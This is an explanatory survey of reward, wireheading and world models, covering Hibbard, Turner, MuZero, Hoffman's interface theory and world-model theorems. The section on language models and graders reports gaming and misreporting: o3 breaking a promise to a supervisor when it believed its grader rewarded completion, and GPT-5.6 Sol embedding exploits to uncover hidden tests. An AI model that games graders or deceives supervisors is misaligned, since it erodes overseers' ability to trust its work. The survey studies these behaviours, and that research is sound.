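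Tomasik (2014) says the difference depends on whether an agent judges a change by its present values or by the values it will have afterwards. An agent can give itself a perfect score by rewriting its values only if it judges by the later ones. He imagines a parent who gives a weight of 1 to her own happiness and 0.5 to that of each of her two children. Her happiness is now 5 and each child's is 8, so her total is 13. A drug would raise her own happiness to 10 but lower each child's to 2 through neglect. Her total would then be 12 by her present values, so she refuses. If the drug would also make her indifferent to the children, only her own happiness would count by her later values. Taking the drug would then raise her total from 5 to 10 and look like an excellent decision.

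Refusing in this way takes foresight, which a simple trial-and-error learner lacks. In de Font Reaulx's slides, someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, without first eating it and regretting it. A learner that changes its estimates only after trying the drug gets no such warning.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns the idea into a design for artificial agents. The agent works out its utility in two steps. It first finds the model of its environment, $q_0$, that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the states of the world that the model describes:

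$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't currently see. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and his satisfaction depends on how they really are. He therefore has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from keeping track of them. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his model of the real world.

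A cleaning robot built this way could get utility 1 if the kitchen is clean and 0 if it is not. If it used a delusion box to show itself a picture of a spotless kitchen, the picture would be no evidence that the real kitchen was clean. If its model still gives the kitchen a 10% chance of being clean, its expected utility is 0.1. The robot will clean if doing so would raise that chance to 95%.

This design gives the robot a reason to be accurate, but only about the things its utility depends on. It also makes the agent's success depend on a good model. Hibbard's designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, then hope the description matches something in it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard says the approach can't work in every environment. He uses examples rather than a general proof to show that such agents avoid deluding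 themselves, but he proves, under some standard assumptions, that an agent able to change its utility function will choose not to.

### Can learning from reward create an addict?

Hibbard's agent cares about the world because someone designed it to. Most real systems get whatever aims they have from training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, uses the drug comparison to argue that training with reward need not produce a reward seeker. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* points out that if those theorems applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts. Suppose that cocaine worth 1,000 units of reward is 100 steps away and each step of delay reduces its value by 1%. Its value at the start would be about 366, so a person with no better option would have to go and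 get it.

The theorems assume that the learner tries everything. No sensible learner does, which is why people don't go looking for cocaine. By the time someone could find the drug, she usually cares about other things and can see that taking it would stop her from pursuing them. In the same way, a robot that has come to care about picking up rubbish could understand that pressing its own reward button would make it care about pressing the button instead, and so would leave the button alone. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do, just as one would keep cocaine away from a baby.

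He accepts that people care about reward. He thinks that if most people had to choose between a pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, they would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He also exempts AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without learning a world model.

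Critics reply that even these methods can produce a system that goes after reward. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If the network has no memory, training teaches it to pull the rewarded lever, say the left one, and it keeps pulling left after the experimenter swaps them. If it can remember its recent rewards and has trained through many swaps, it switches levers after a few failures without further training, because it has learned a procedure for finding reward. It is less clear whether that makes it an addict in Turner's sense. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, and this network has no task apart from getting reward.

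Another reply is that training selects whatever scores best, so a system that works out what will earn reward should eventually displace one that merely does the task. Turner answers that although evolution selected people for spreading their genes, few people make that their aim. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If reward and the intended task never diverge during training, a reward seeker has no advantage. But real graders have flaws, and every flaw that a system can exploit gives the reward seeker an advantage.

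### Language models and their graders

Large language models also differ from Turner's rubbish-collecting robot because they learn to predict text, including text about reward, before they receive any reward. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about graders that the models can already produce.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to distinguish the two. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while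 OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents that swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, which used harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks, the preference for siding with the grader also tended to grow during training. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught it to reward-hack.

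The researchers conveyed the grader's preference through documents rather than in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and do what it thought the tester wanted. The documents also described what users want, since the model might otherwise have inferred that users share the grader's preference. Before using the method on o3, the researchers checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please one particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority. On the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than either percentage alone.

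This is strong evidence that training can make a model act on what it believes its grader rewards, but it doesn't establish that the model wants reward the way an addict wants a drug. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. OpenAI found in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that explicit reasoning about reward increased during o3's training, but considers it hard to tell whether reward is an end or a means for the model. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several similar motives are at least as plausible as caring about reward in particular.

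*Demand characteristics: a threat model for reward seeking* also offers an explanation that needs no misaligned goal. Psychologists use "demand characteristics" for the cues from which volunteers infer what an experimenter hopes to see. In the paper's explanation, a model starts out knowing about graders and guesses what each exercise is testing. Good guesses earn reward, which strengthens the habit of guessing. A model could develop this habit without being addicted to reward, just as a student can work out what an examiner wants without being addicted to marks.

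Whatever the motive, the behaviour often involves an interest in how scoring works. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A drug user who wants only the next dose has little use for pharmacology, but a system that must earn its score from an unfamiliar grader needs to find out how the grader judges. It can still get this wrong, as in the o3 experiment, where the documents were fictional and the late version of the model kept or broke its promise depending on which ones it had learned.

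## What can an agent get wrong about the world without losing reward?

An agent that earns reward has to be right about whatever affects its reward, such as how a grader judges its work, but it can be wrong about everything else without losing reward. Researchers who build planning agents have worked out how much an agent can get wrong in this way, and some build agents that take advantage of it.

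### False models that plan well

An agent that plans with a world model repeats one small calculation many times. It takes the reward it expects from its next action and adds the average value of the situations that might follow. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each situation a value, the calculation is:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

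$s$ is the present situation, $A$ is the action the policy picks, $S'$ is the next situation according to the model, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

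Suppose the cleaning robot has a worn wheel. When it leaves its dock, it ends up in the kitchen with probability 0.9 and in the hall with probability 0.1. Its world model swaps these probabilities. If both rooms are equally dusty and reaching either is worth 5, the true model gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5, and the false model gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. The robot therefore plans as well as it would with the true model, and it can never detect the mistake from its reward.

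Now suppose the owner decides that only the kitchen matters, so reaching it is worth 10 and reaching the hall is worth 0. The true model predicts an average reward of 9 for leaving the dock, and the false model predicts 1. If the robot could earn a certain 4 by cleaning around its dock, the false model would lead it to stay there and lose 5 on average. The model was just as false before the change, but the error didn't reduce the robot's reward then.

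The new goal also exposes the error completely. A model that gets the answer 9 must give the kitchen a probability of 0.9, because no other probability times 10 makes 9. In larger worlds, each new policy or function that a model must match leaves it less room to be wrong. With 10 situations and 4 actions, a model has 360 free probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that matching the truth for 4 sufficiently different policies and 5 sufficiently different functions leaves at most 200 of them free, and that with 10 such functions instead of 5, none are left. A model that matches the truth for all policies and all functions must be the true model.

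An agent with one reward signal needs only the value functions that its own reward gives rise to. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many false models pass this test even when it covers every possible policy, and the best policy according to any of them is also the best policy in the real world. These models can be wrong in any way about things that never affect value, such as the background of an image. The robot could believe that the television in the hall shows the same film for ever and still clean the flat perfectly.

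So an agent can succeed perfectly at one task without a true model. But the guarantee depends on the model giving the right value for every policy, or fixed way of behaving, including those the agent has never tried. If the model is wrong about one policy, and that policy is the best, the agent may miss it.

Trying to be accurate can even reduce reward when an agent's model is too small to capture everything. A small model that uses its capacity to predict the television may have too little left to predict the dust. Grimm and colleagues (2020) show that choosing the model that fits the observed events most closely can mean rejecting one that would have allowed perfect planning.

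### What MuZero learns

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, is the best-known system built in this way. It plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, and it learned to play Atari video games well without being given their rules. It has three neural networks:

1. The representation network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
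3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which actions look promising.

MuZero plans by running its dynamics network forward along many possible sequences of actions. It is trained to match its predicted rewards to the rewards it received in a stretch of real play, its predicted values to the rewards that followed plus a later estimate of value, and its predicted policy to how often its search tried each action. This training doesn't require the hidden state to contain a picture of the board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general approach as deliberate misspecification, in which the model stays correct about value even where it is wrong about what the agent will observe.

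He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is correct about value. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They then compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually brought.

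| Task | Agents | Training steps | Longest prediction tested on the agent's own policy | Planning without guidance from the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | 10 steps | Partly works, but well below planning with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1,000,000 | 10 steps | Fails completely |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | 5 steps | Fails completely |

The model's predictions were almost perfect a step or so ahead, but the errors grew steadily with distance, even for the agent's usual behaviour. The researchers checked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

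The last column of the table comes from an experiment on planning. MuZero normally searches first among the actions that have high probability under its learned policy. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, the search treated all actions alike and reached regions where the model was wrong. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gains were modest compared with those possible with the true model. In Breakout, planning did not beat the learned policy.

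These results show that MuZero's model is wrong in ways that value equivalence doesn't allow. A value-equivalent model can be wrong about things that don't affect reward, like the television, but has to be right about things that do, like the dust. MuZero's model is also wrong about reward, mostly for actions that MuZero wouldn't take. MuZero can still do well because its habits keep it from acting on these errors. Similarly, a person who always drives the same road to work can be badly wrong about the other roads, including one that would be quicker.

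Later results for board games are more encouraging. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a fourth network, trained to reconstruct images of the game from MuZero's hidden states. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the reconstructed boards stayed close to the real ones for several imagined moves but were blurred by move 20. In three Atari games, the images matched the real screens for about five steps, the number the models were trained to predict, and then drifted. Small moving objects were reconstructed least accurately, and in Breakout the ball was missing even from the reconstruction of the current screen. The agents still played well, because a search over many continuations can make up for errors in some of them. Very large searches, however, made play worse.

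This study is only partial evidence about what reward alone teaches, because Guei and colleagues trained the whole system to reconstruct images as well as to predict reward. Ordinary MuZero training gives the network less incentive to encode the board. The missing ball also does not prove that the agent had lost track of it, since a ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out of the image adds almost nothing to the training loss. The study does show that adding the fourth network gave no consistent advantage across the five games. Agents with it scored 359 in Breakout against 383 without it, and 4,529 against 3,733 in Ms. Pacman.

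### Certainty where there is none

A value-equivalent agent can also be wrong about whether the world is predictable. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a model with no randomness can be good enough for one-step planning in a random world. Nine times in ten, the robot with the worn wheel reaches a room worth 10, and otherwise it reaches a room worth 0. Its model could replace both rooms with a single imaginary room worth 9. The robot would then value leaving the dock correctly, but its model would not include the wheel's unreliability.

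Voelcker and colleagues also found a flaw in how MuZero-style training treats models that include chance. Apart from a term that is the same for every model, the training penalty is the squared error in the model's average predicted value plus the variance of its predictions. The true model gets the average right, but it predicts 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. A false model in which the robot always reaches the kitchen predicts an average of 10 instead of 9, so its squared error is 1 and its variance is 0. The false model therefore gets a penalty of 1, lower than the true model's 9, because it leaves out the chance of failure.

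Unlike the imaginary room, this mistake reduces reward, because the model now overvalues leaving the dock. It comes from the training method, and Voelcker and colleagues remove it by drawing at least two predictions from the model and subtracting their estimated variance from the penalty. An agent trained on reward can therefore have false beliefs either because they make no difference to reward or because imperfect training fails to remove them even though they reduce it.

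### Does evolution favour accurate senses?

Natural selection raises a similar question about living things. It favours animals with high *fitness*, which is success at surviving and reproducing. Many vision scientists assume that accurate senses make an animal fitter, and that evolution has therefore given people a mostly accurate view of the world. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks evolution has done nearly the opposite. In his *interface theory*, the senses work like the icons on a computer screen, which help the user because they hide what goes on inside the machine.

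A resource that is harmful in both shortage and excess illustrates the idea. Suppose that a pool can hold anything from 0 to 100 units of water. An animal's fitness is 10 at 50 units and falls in a straight line to 0 at either end, where the animal dies of thirst or drowns. The animal has only two sensations. If they divide the pools truthfully into "less than 50" and "more than 50", average fitness is 5 for both, so the sensations don't help the animal choose a pool. If one sensation covers 25 to 75 units and the other covers both extremes, average fitness is 7.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The animal can now choose well, but it can't tell whether a bad pool has too little water or too much.

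Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Hoffman is one of the authors, and the proof described here is the one in their 2017 preprint. They imagine organisms competing for territories, and compare two strategies:

- *Truth*: for each sensation, the organism works out which state of the world most probably caused it. It then chooses the sensation whose most probable cause offers the most fitness.
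- *Fitness-only*: for each sensation, the organism averages the fitness of all the states that might have caused it, weighted by their probabilities. It chooses the sensation with the highest average.

Both organisms have the same senses. Both know how probable each state of the world is, given what they sense, and how much fitness each state offers. Each makes only one kind of choice at a time, such as where to feed. The pool example compares two sets of senses, whereas the theorem compares two ways of using the same senses.

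The preprint gives an example with three foods and two sensations. The probabilities below follow from its figures.

| Food | Fitness | Probability given sensation A | Probability given sensation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

The Truth organism concludes that A is probably food 2 and B is probably food 3. Food 2 is better, so it chooses A, which gives an average fitness of 5. The Fitness-only organism calculates the average fitness for each choice, 5 for A and 6.6 for B, and chooses B. It does better because B is more likely than A to be the rare and very nourishing food 1, a possibility that the Truth organism ignores.

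The theorem extends this to all possible fitness functions and starting probabilities. If organisms have $|X|$ different sensations, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least:

$$\frac{|X| - 3}{|X| - 1}$$

That is one third for 4 sensations, 78% for 10 and 98% for 100. Fitness-only by definition chooses the option with the highest average fitness, so Truth can at best tie with it, which happens when both strategies favour the same option. To prove the result, Prakash and colleagues count the ways this could happen and show that its probability is no more than $2/(|X| - 1)$.

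This count treats the two favourites as if they were paired at random, but both depend on the same fitness function, so they will often agree. If each sensation had only one possible cause, the two organisms' favourites would always agree, however many sensations they had, and the bound would be false. Fitness-only gains an advantage when a single sensation can be caused by many states of the world with very different payoffs. Some sensations are like that, but the theorem gives no reason to think most are.

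### What counts as truth

The bigger difficulty is that the losing strategy's name, Truth, is misleading. Both organisms have the same accurate probabilities for every food, but the Fitness-only organism uses all of them, while the Truth organism keeps only the most likely state. Anyone who values accurate beliefs would recommend the Fitness-only strategy, which is also how AIXI chooses its actions. The theorem shows that a complete and accurate set of probabilities beats a single best guess, but not that an organism with false probabilities would beat one with true ones.

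Prakash and colleagues reply that they gave both strategies the same probabilities so that the two could compete on equal terms, and that they do not believe perception estimates the state of an objective world at all. The abstract of the 2021 version presents the result as following from the assumption that it does. The theorem would then be an argument against that assumption, based on what follows from it. But someone who thinks that perception does estimate the state of the world can accept the result and keep that view, because it implies only that they should keep track of their uncertainty. Hoffman's larger claim, that space and physical objects may themselves belong to the interface, needs a separate argument.

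### Creatures with changing goals

Animals want different things at different times, and this kind of change caused problems for the robot's false model. Prakash and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that at any moment both organisms face the same fitness function, so the speed at which the function changes doesn't affect the result of the comparison.

The reply is correct about the Fitness-only strategy as defined, but it relies on that strategy having accurate probabilities. Suppose the animal's needs change and foods 1 and 2 swap their fitness values. An organism that knows how likely each food is can recalculate, find that A is now worth 14.8 on average while B is still worth 6.6, and switch to A. An organism that had stored only "B is better than A" would keep choosing B and lose more than half of the available fitness. So the theorem still holds when goals change, but only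 for an organism that has accurate probabilities for its foods.

Another version of the objection concerns the senses. Animals cannot grow new eyes for each task, so the same sensations have to serve for finding fruit and for avoiding predators. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, describes simulations by Berke and colleagues (2022) in which organisms with fixed senses and many tasks did best when their perception was accurate. Dalla Riva then proves a general version. For any two states of the world, he takes the difference between their payoffs in each task, squares it, and averages over all the tasks the animal faces. Merging the two states into one sensation makes the animal worse off exactly when this average is above zero.

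In the pool example, 20 units and 80 units both give a fitness of 4, so an animal that only chooses between pools can treat them as the same. An animal that can also add or drain water needs to tell them apart. Dalla Riva credits a 2015 paper by the vision scientist Barton Anderson with the point that an animal that keeps itself in balance has to know in which direction it is off balance. Hoffman and a co-author had already raised the question of many tasks in 2012, and guessed that senses serving many purposes would not become more truthful.

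This reply changes two of the theorem's assumptions, so it does not refute the theorem. It lets evolution alter the senses, which Prakash and colleagues hold fixed, and it judges them across many tasks instead of one. Both changes make the model more like real animals, so the reply gives good reason not to apply the theorem directly to them. But it defends only a limited kind of accuracy. Dalla Riva's animals keep the distinctions that matter to some task and can lose all the others. When they have too few sensations to represent every distinction that matters, they lose some of those too. They would be as ignorant as MuZero of anything that never affected their success. Separate theorems address whether enough different goals would force an agent to model everything.

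### Moving through space

Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, objects that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An organism choosing between two foods only needs to rank them, but a bee landing on a flower has to control its speed and direction continuously, and small errors about where things are can kill it. Worden argues that this pressure has acted on animals at every waking moment for more than 500 million years, so their internal models of nearby space should be almost as good as their senses allow.

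His argument also goes beyond the theorem, in which organisms only choose between territories. It is persuasive about relations such as near and far or left and right, because no single ranking of places by fitness would tell a bee how to fly around a branch. It is less persuasive as evidence that animals have nearly the best possible model. For that, Worden relies mostly on the observation that insects fly and land well, and on the claim that any species with a better model would have driven the rest to extinction. His own simulations show that the errors he expects in neural memory would badly degrade the model, so he proposes that brains store locations in a wave instead, an idea he admits is unconventional.

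Hoffman could also accept that a bee's model has to guide its flight and still deny that the model resembles reality. Worden says that an animal needs to act *as if* it had calculated the probabilities correctly, and that simpler shortcuts can work when choices are simple. He thinks there are no shortcuts for space, because every movement depends on it. If he is right, a bee's model must at least preserve the distances and directions that its movements depend on, which would make it accurate about the structure of the bee's surroundings, whatever they are ultimately made of.

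### When a false picture pays

In most of these cases, a false belief survives because it doesn't reduce reward. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated a population in which false beliefs spread because they helped. The 500 agents each had three neighbours in a network and played the prisoner's dilemma with them. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The real payoffs determined which agents reproduced, but each agent made decisions using inherited beliefs about the payoffs, and these beliefs could mutate.

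When cooperating brought a benefit of about 4.3 times its cost, most agents evolved a picture in which cooperation was the only sensible choice, and none evolved the correct one. When the benefit was only about 2.1 times the cost, most agents evolved a roughly correct picture. An agent surrounded by cooperators could have gained more in the next round by defecting. The false pictures still spread because offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours and do well together.

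It's debatable whether these agents are deluded. Each one acts on two numbers that stand for how good certain outcomes are. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say the numbers could represent either mistaken perceptions or emotional biases, such as a dislike of inequality. An agent that cooperates because it dislikes inequality wants something other than the payoff that drives its evolution, but it has no false belief about the game. The simulation would give the same results under either interpretation.

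## When does earning reward force an agent to model the world accurately?

An agent can keep a false model of the world as long as the model's errors don't reduce its reward. Some researchers expect this to become rare as agents face richer worlds. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesise that perception, knowledge, memory, language and social intelligence arise because they help an agent to maximise reward. They imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It would need perception to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, knowledge of what utensils are like, and memory of where they are. It might also need language to predict a mess from what people say, and social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

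Critics answered that a much simpler robot could score as well. A machine that washes everything within reach once an hour doesn't need to tell dirty plates from clean ones. If that keeps the kitchen spotless, learning more would not increase the machine's reward. Silver and colleagues could reply that this shortcut would fail in a busier household, where children leave plates behind the sofa. The shortcut works in some households and fails in others, but the hypothesis does not specify how much a robot must be able to do before every such shortcut fails.

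### Many goals in one world

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that supposedly showed that anything good at controlling a system must be a model of it. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that an agent can do without a model, since the world is its own best model and the agent can observe it directly.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the "model" in Conant and Ashby's theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every situation. They prove a stronger result about *goal-conditioned* agents. Such an agent receives a goal along with its observations, so a tester can give the same agent many different goals. Two numbers describe how capable it is:

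- The *goal depth*, $n$, is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent may have to achieve in order. "Clean the kitchen, then the hall, then return to the dock" has depth 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order.
- The *failure rate*, $\delta$, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this one must succeed at least 60% of the time. The limit applies to every goal up to depth $n$.

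The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state of the world, and does not act at random. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers still define "world model" loosely. Here it has a narrow meaning: an estimate, for every state and action, of how probable each next state is. Let $P$ be one of these true probabilities and $\hat P$ the estimate that a tester can work out from the agent's choices. Theorem 1 states that:

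$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. An agent cannot be good at enough long goals without having accurate information about what its actions do.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof is a recipe for questioning the agent. Take the cleaning robot with the worn wheel, which reaches the kitchen on 90% of its departures from the dock. The tester gives it a goal that it can satisfy in two ways:

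1. It beeps, then leaves the dock 50 times and reaches the kitchen *at most* $k$ times.
2. It flashes its light, then leaves the dock 50 times and reaches the kitchen *more than* $k$ times.

The robot's first action commits it to one option. If $k$ is 10, a competent robot flashes its light, because it will almost certainly reach the kitchen more than 10 times. The tester repeats the question with larger values of $k$ until the robot switches to beeping. For $k = 44$, the chance of reaching the kitchen at most 44 times is about 38%, so the robot still flashes. For $k = 45$, the chance is about 57%, so it beeps. Dividing 45 by 50 gives 0.9, the true probability.

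A robot that believed the probability was 0.1 would start beeping at $k = 5$, so for $k = 25$ it would commit to an option with almost no chance of success. With a single reward, this false belief could be harmless, as it was when both rooms were worth the same to the robot, but here it always leads the robot to choose badly for some of the goals.

Fifty departures correspond to a goal depth of 101, since each takes two sub-goals and the opening beep or flash takes one. For a perfect agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$, the theorem allows an error of about 0.07 when $P$ is 0.5. When $P$ is 0.01, the allowed error is about 0.014, which exceeds the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero.

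In this case, it would be zero. Suppose the robot ends up under the sofa on 1% of departures. The chance that this never happens in 50 departures is about 61%, so even for $k = 0$ the robot chooses "at most $k$ times". It makes the same choice for every larger $k$, as it would if it could never end up under the sofa. A tester therefore can't use these questions to distinguish an event with a probability below about 1.4% from one that never happens. The tester could learn more by asking the robot to compare the sofa with another unlikely event of known probability. But Richens and colleagues point out that, whatever the depth, some events can be so rare that the agent need not learn them. A fire might be such an event for a household robot.

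An agent can fail often and still have to model the world accurately. An agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent has $\delta = 0.99$. If it manages this for every goal up to depth 10,001, the allowed error for $P = 0.5$ is again about 0.07. Long goals are so sensitive to the odds that even modest success at all of them requires accurate information.

### Agents that look one step ahead

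The result depends on the agent planning over several steps. Theorem 2 covers agents that only have to bring about some outcome with their next action. A robot of this kind needs to know which action is most likely to take it to the kitchen, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, to narrow down any of these probabilities. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

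The longer goals of Theorem 1 matter because they force the robot to weigh repeated successes against repeated failures. To do that well, it has to know how likely each outcome is, not just how its actions rank.

### Recovering a model from a trained agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recipe in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained 10 agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error.

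| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recipe still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, as long as an agent did well on average. This matters because real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal of a given depth.

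The experiment is weaker evidence that success creates a world model, because the agents already learned an explicit model from their exploration and planned with it. The recipe used only the agents' choices, so recovering the model tested whether the recipe works, but not whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The error still falls towards zero as the goals get longer, but the guarantee is looser than Theorem 1's.

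Cifuentes also finds simpler questions. The tester can ask the robot to choose between missing the kitchen on its next departure and reaching it several times in a row. Missing once has a probability of 0.1. Reaching the kitchen 21 times in a row has a probability of about 0.109, and 22 times about 0.098. A perfect robot will therefore choose the run of 21 but not the run of 22, which places the true probability of reaching the kitchen between 0.897 and 0.901. For agents that don't act at random, the error from such questions shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the original bound.

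The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot's camera shows only darkness. The robot can still take the better of the two options and then move at random until it has left the dock 50 times. The goal has no deadline, so moving at random works as well as any other method. The robot will never find out whether it has succeeded, but its first choice depends on the odds, so a perfect robot must have them right. The theorem does not show how a robot in the dark could have learned the odds, and its designers might have had to supply them.

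Cifuentes warns that the proof might fail if the agent also had to be quick. The proof also depends on goals that refer to the real state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be perfect without knowing the world. For example, the robot in the dark always observes the same thing, so its actions can't affect whether it meets such a goal.

### What a single reward requires

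Unlike these agents, which pursue many goals, a reward maximiser has one reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much someone would learn about the world from being told the best policy for a single reward. They assume that this person starts out treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely.

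With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. By this symmetry, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds, and ties are negligibly rare. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$, which amounts to

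$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits.}$$

The answer is the same for any non-constant reward that depends on the state, whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed time, its discounted future reward or its long-run average reward.

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, writing down such a policy takes 20 bits, so the policy can carry at most 20 bits of information. That is too little to record even whether each of the 360 free probabilities in a full model of this world is high or low. The 20 bits record which action is best in each state, given the reward. As with the agent that looks one step ahead, this can be information about the world without fixing any one probability.

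Harwood and colleagues assume a perfect agent that sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random. They leave open what an imperfect policy reveals. Even so, their result suggests that the critics of *Reward is enough* are right about a single reward in a simple setting, where the best possible behaviour may require far less information than a full model contains.

Planning further ahead doesn't always help either. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study the values an agent assigns to its actions. They prove that in some worlds with four or more states, no single reward function is enough to recover the probabilities from these values, even if the tester has the values for every policy and every discount rate.

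### Reading a model from an agent's values

Several goals can succeed where one fails. An agent of the kind Orseau called "blind" stores only a value $Q_g(s,a)$, the future reward it expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when its goal is $g$. This value averages the reward $r_g$ and the discounted future value $\gamma V_g$ of each state $s'$ that the action might lead to:

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\right]$$

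Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the world to find $Q$. Letcher and colleagues take the agent's $Q$ as given and search for the probabilities $P$ that make the equation true, a method they call *P-learning*.

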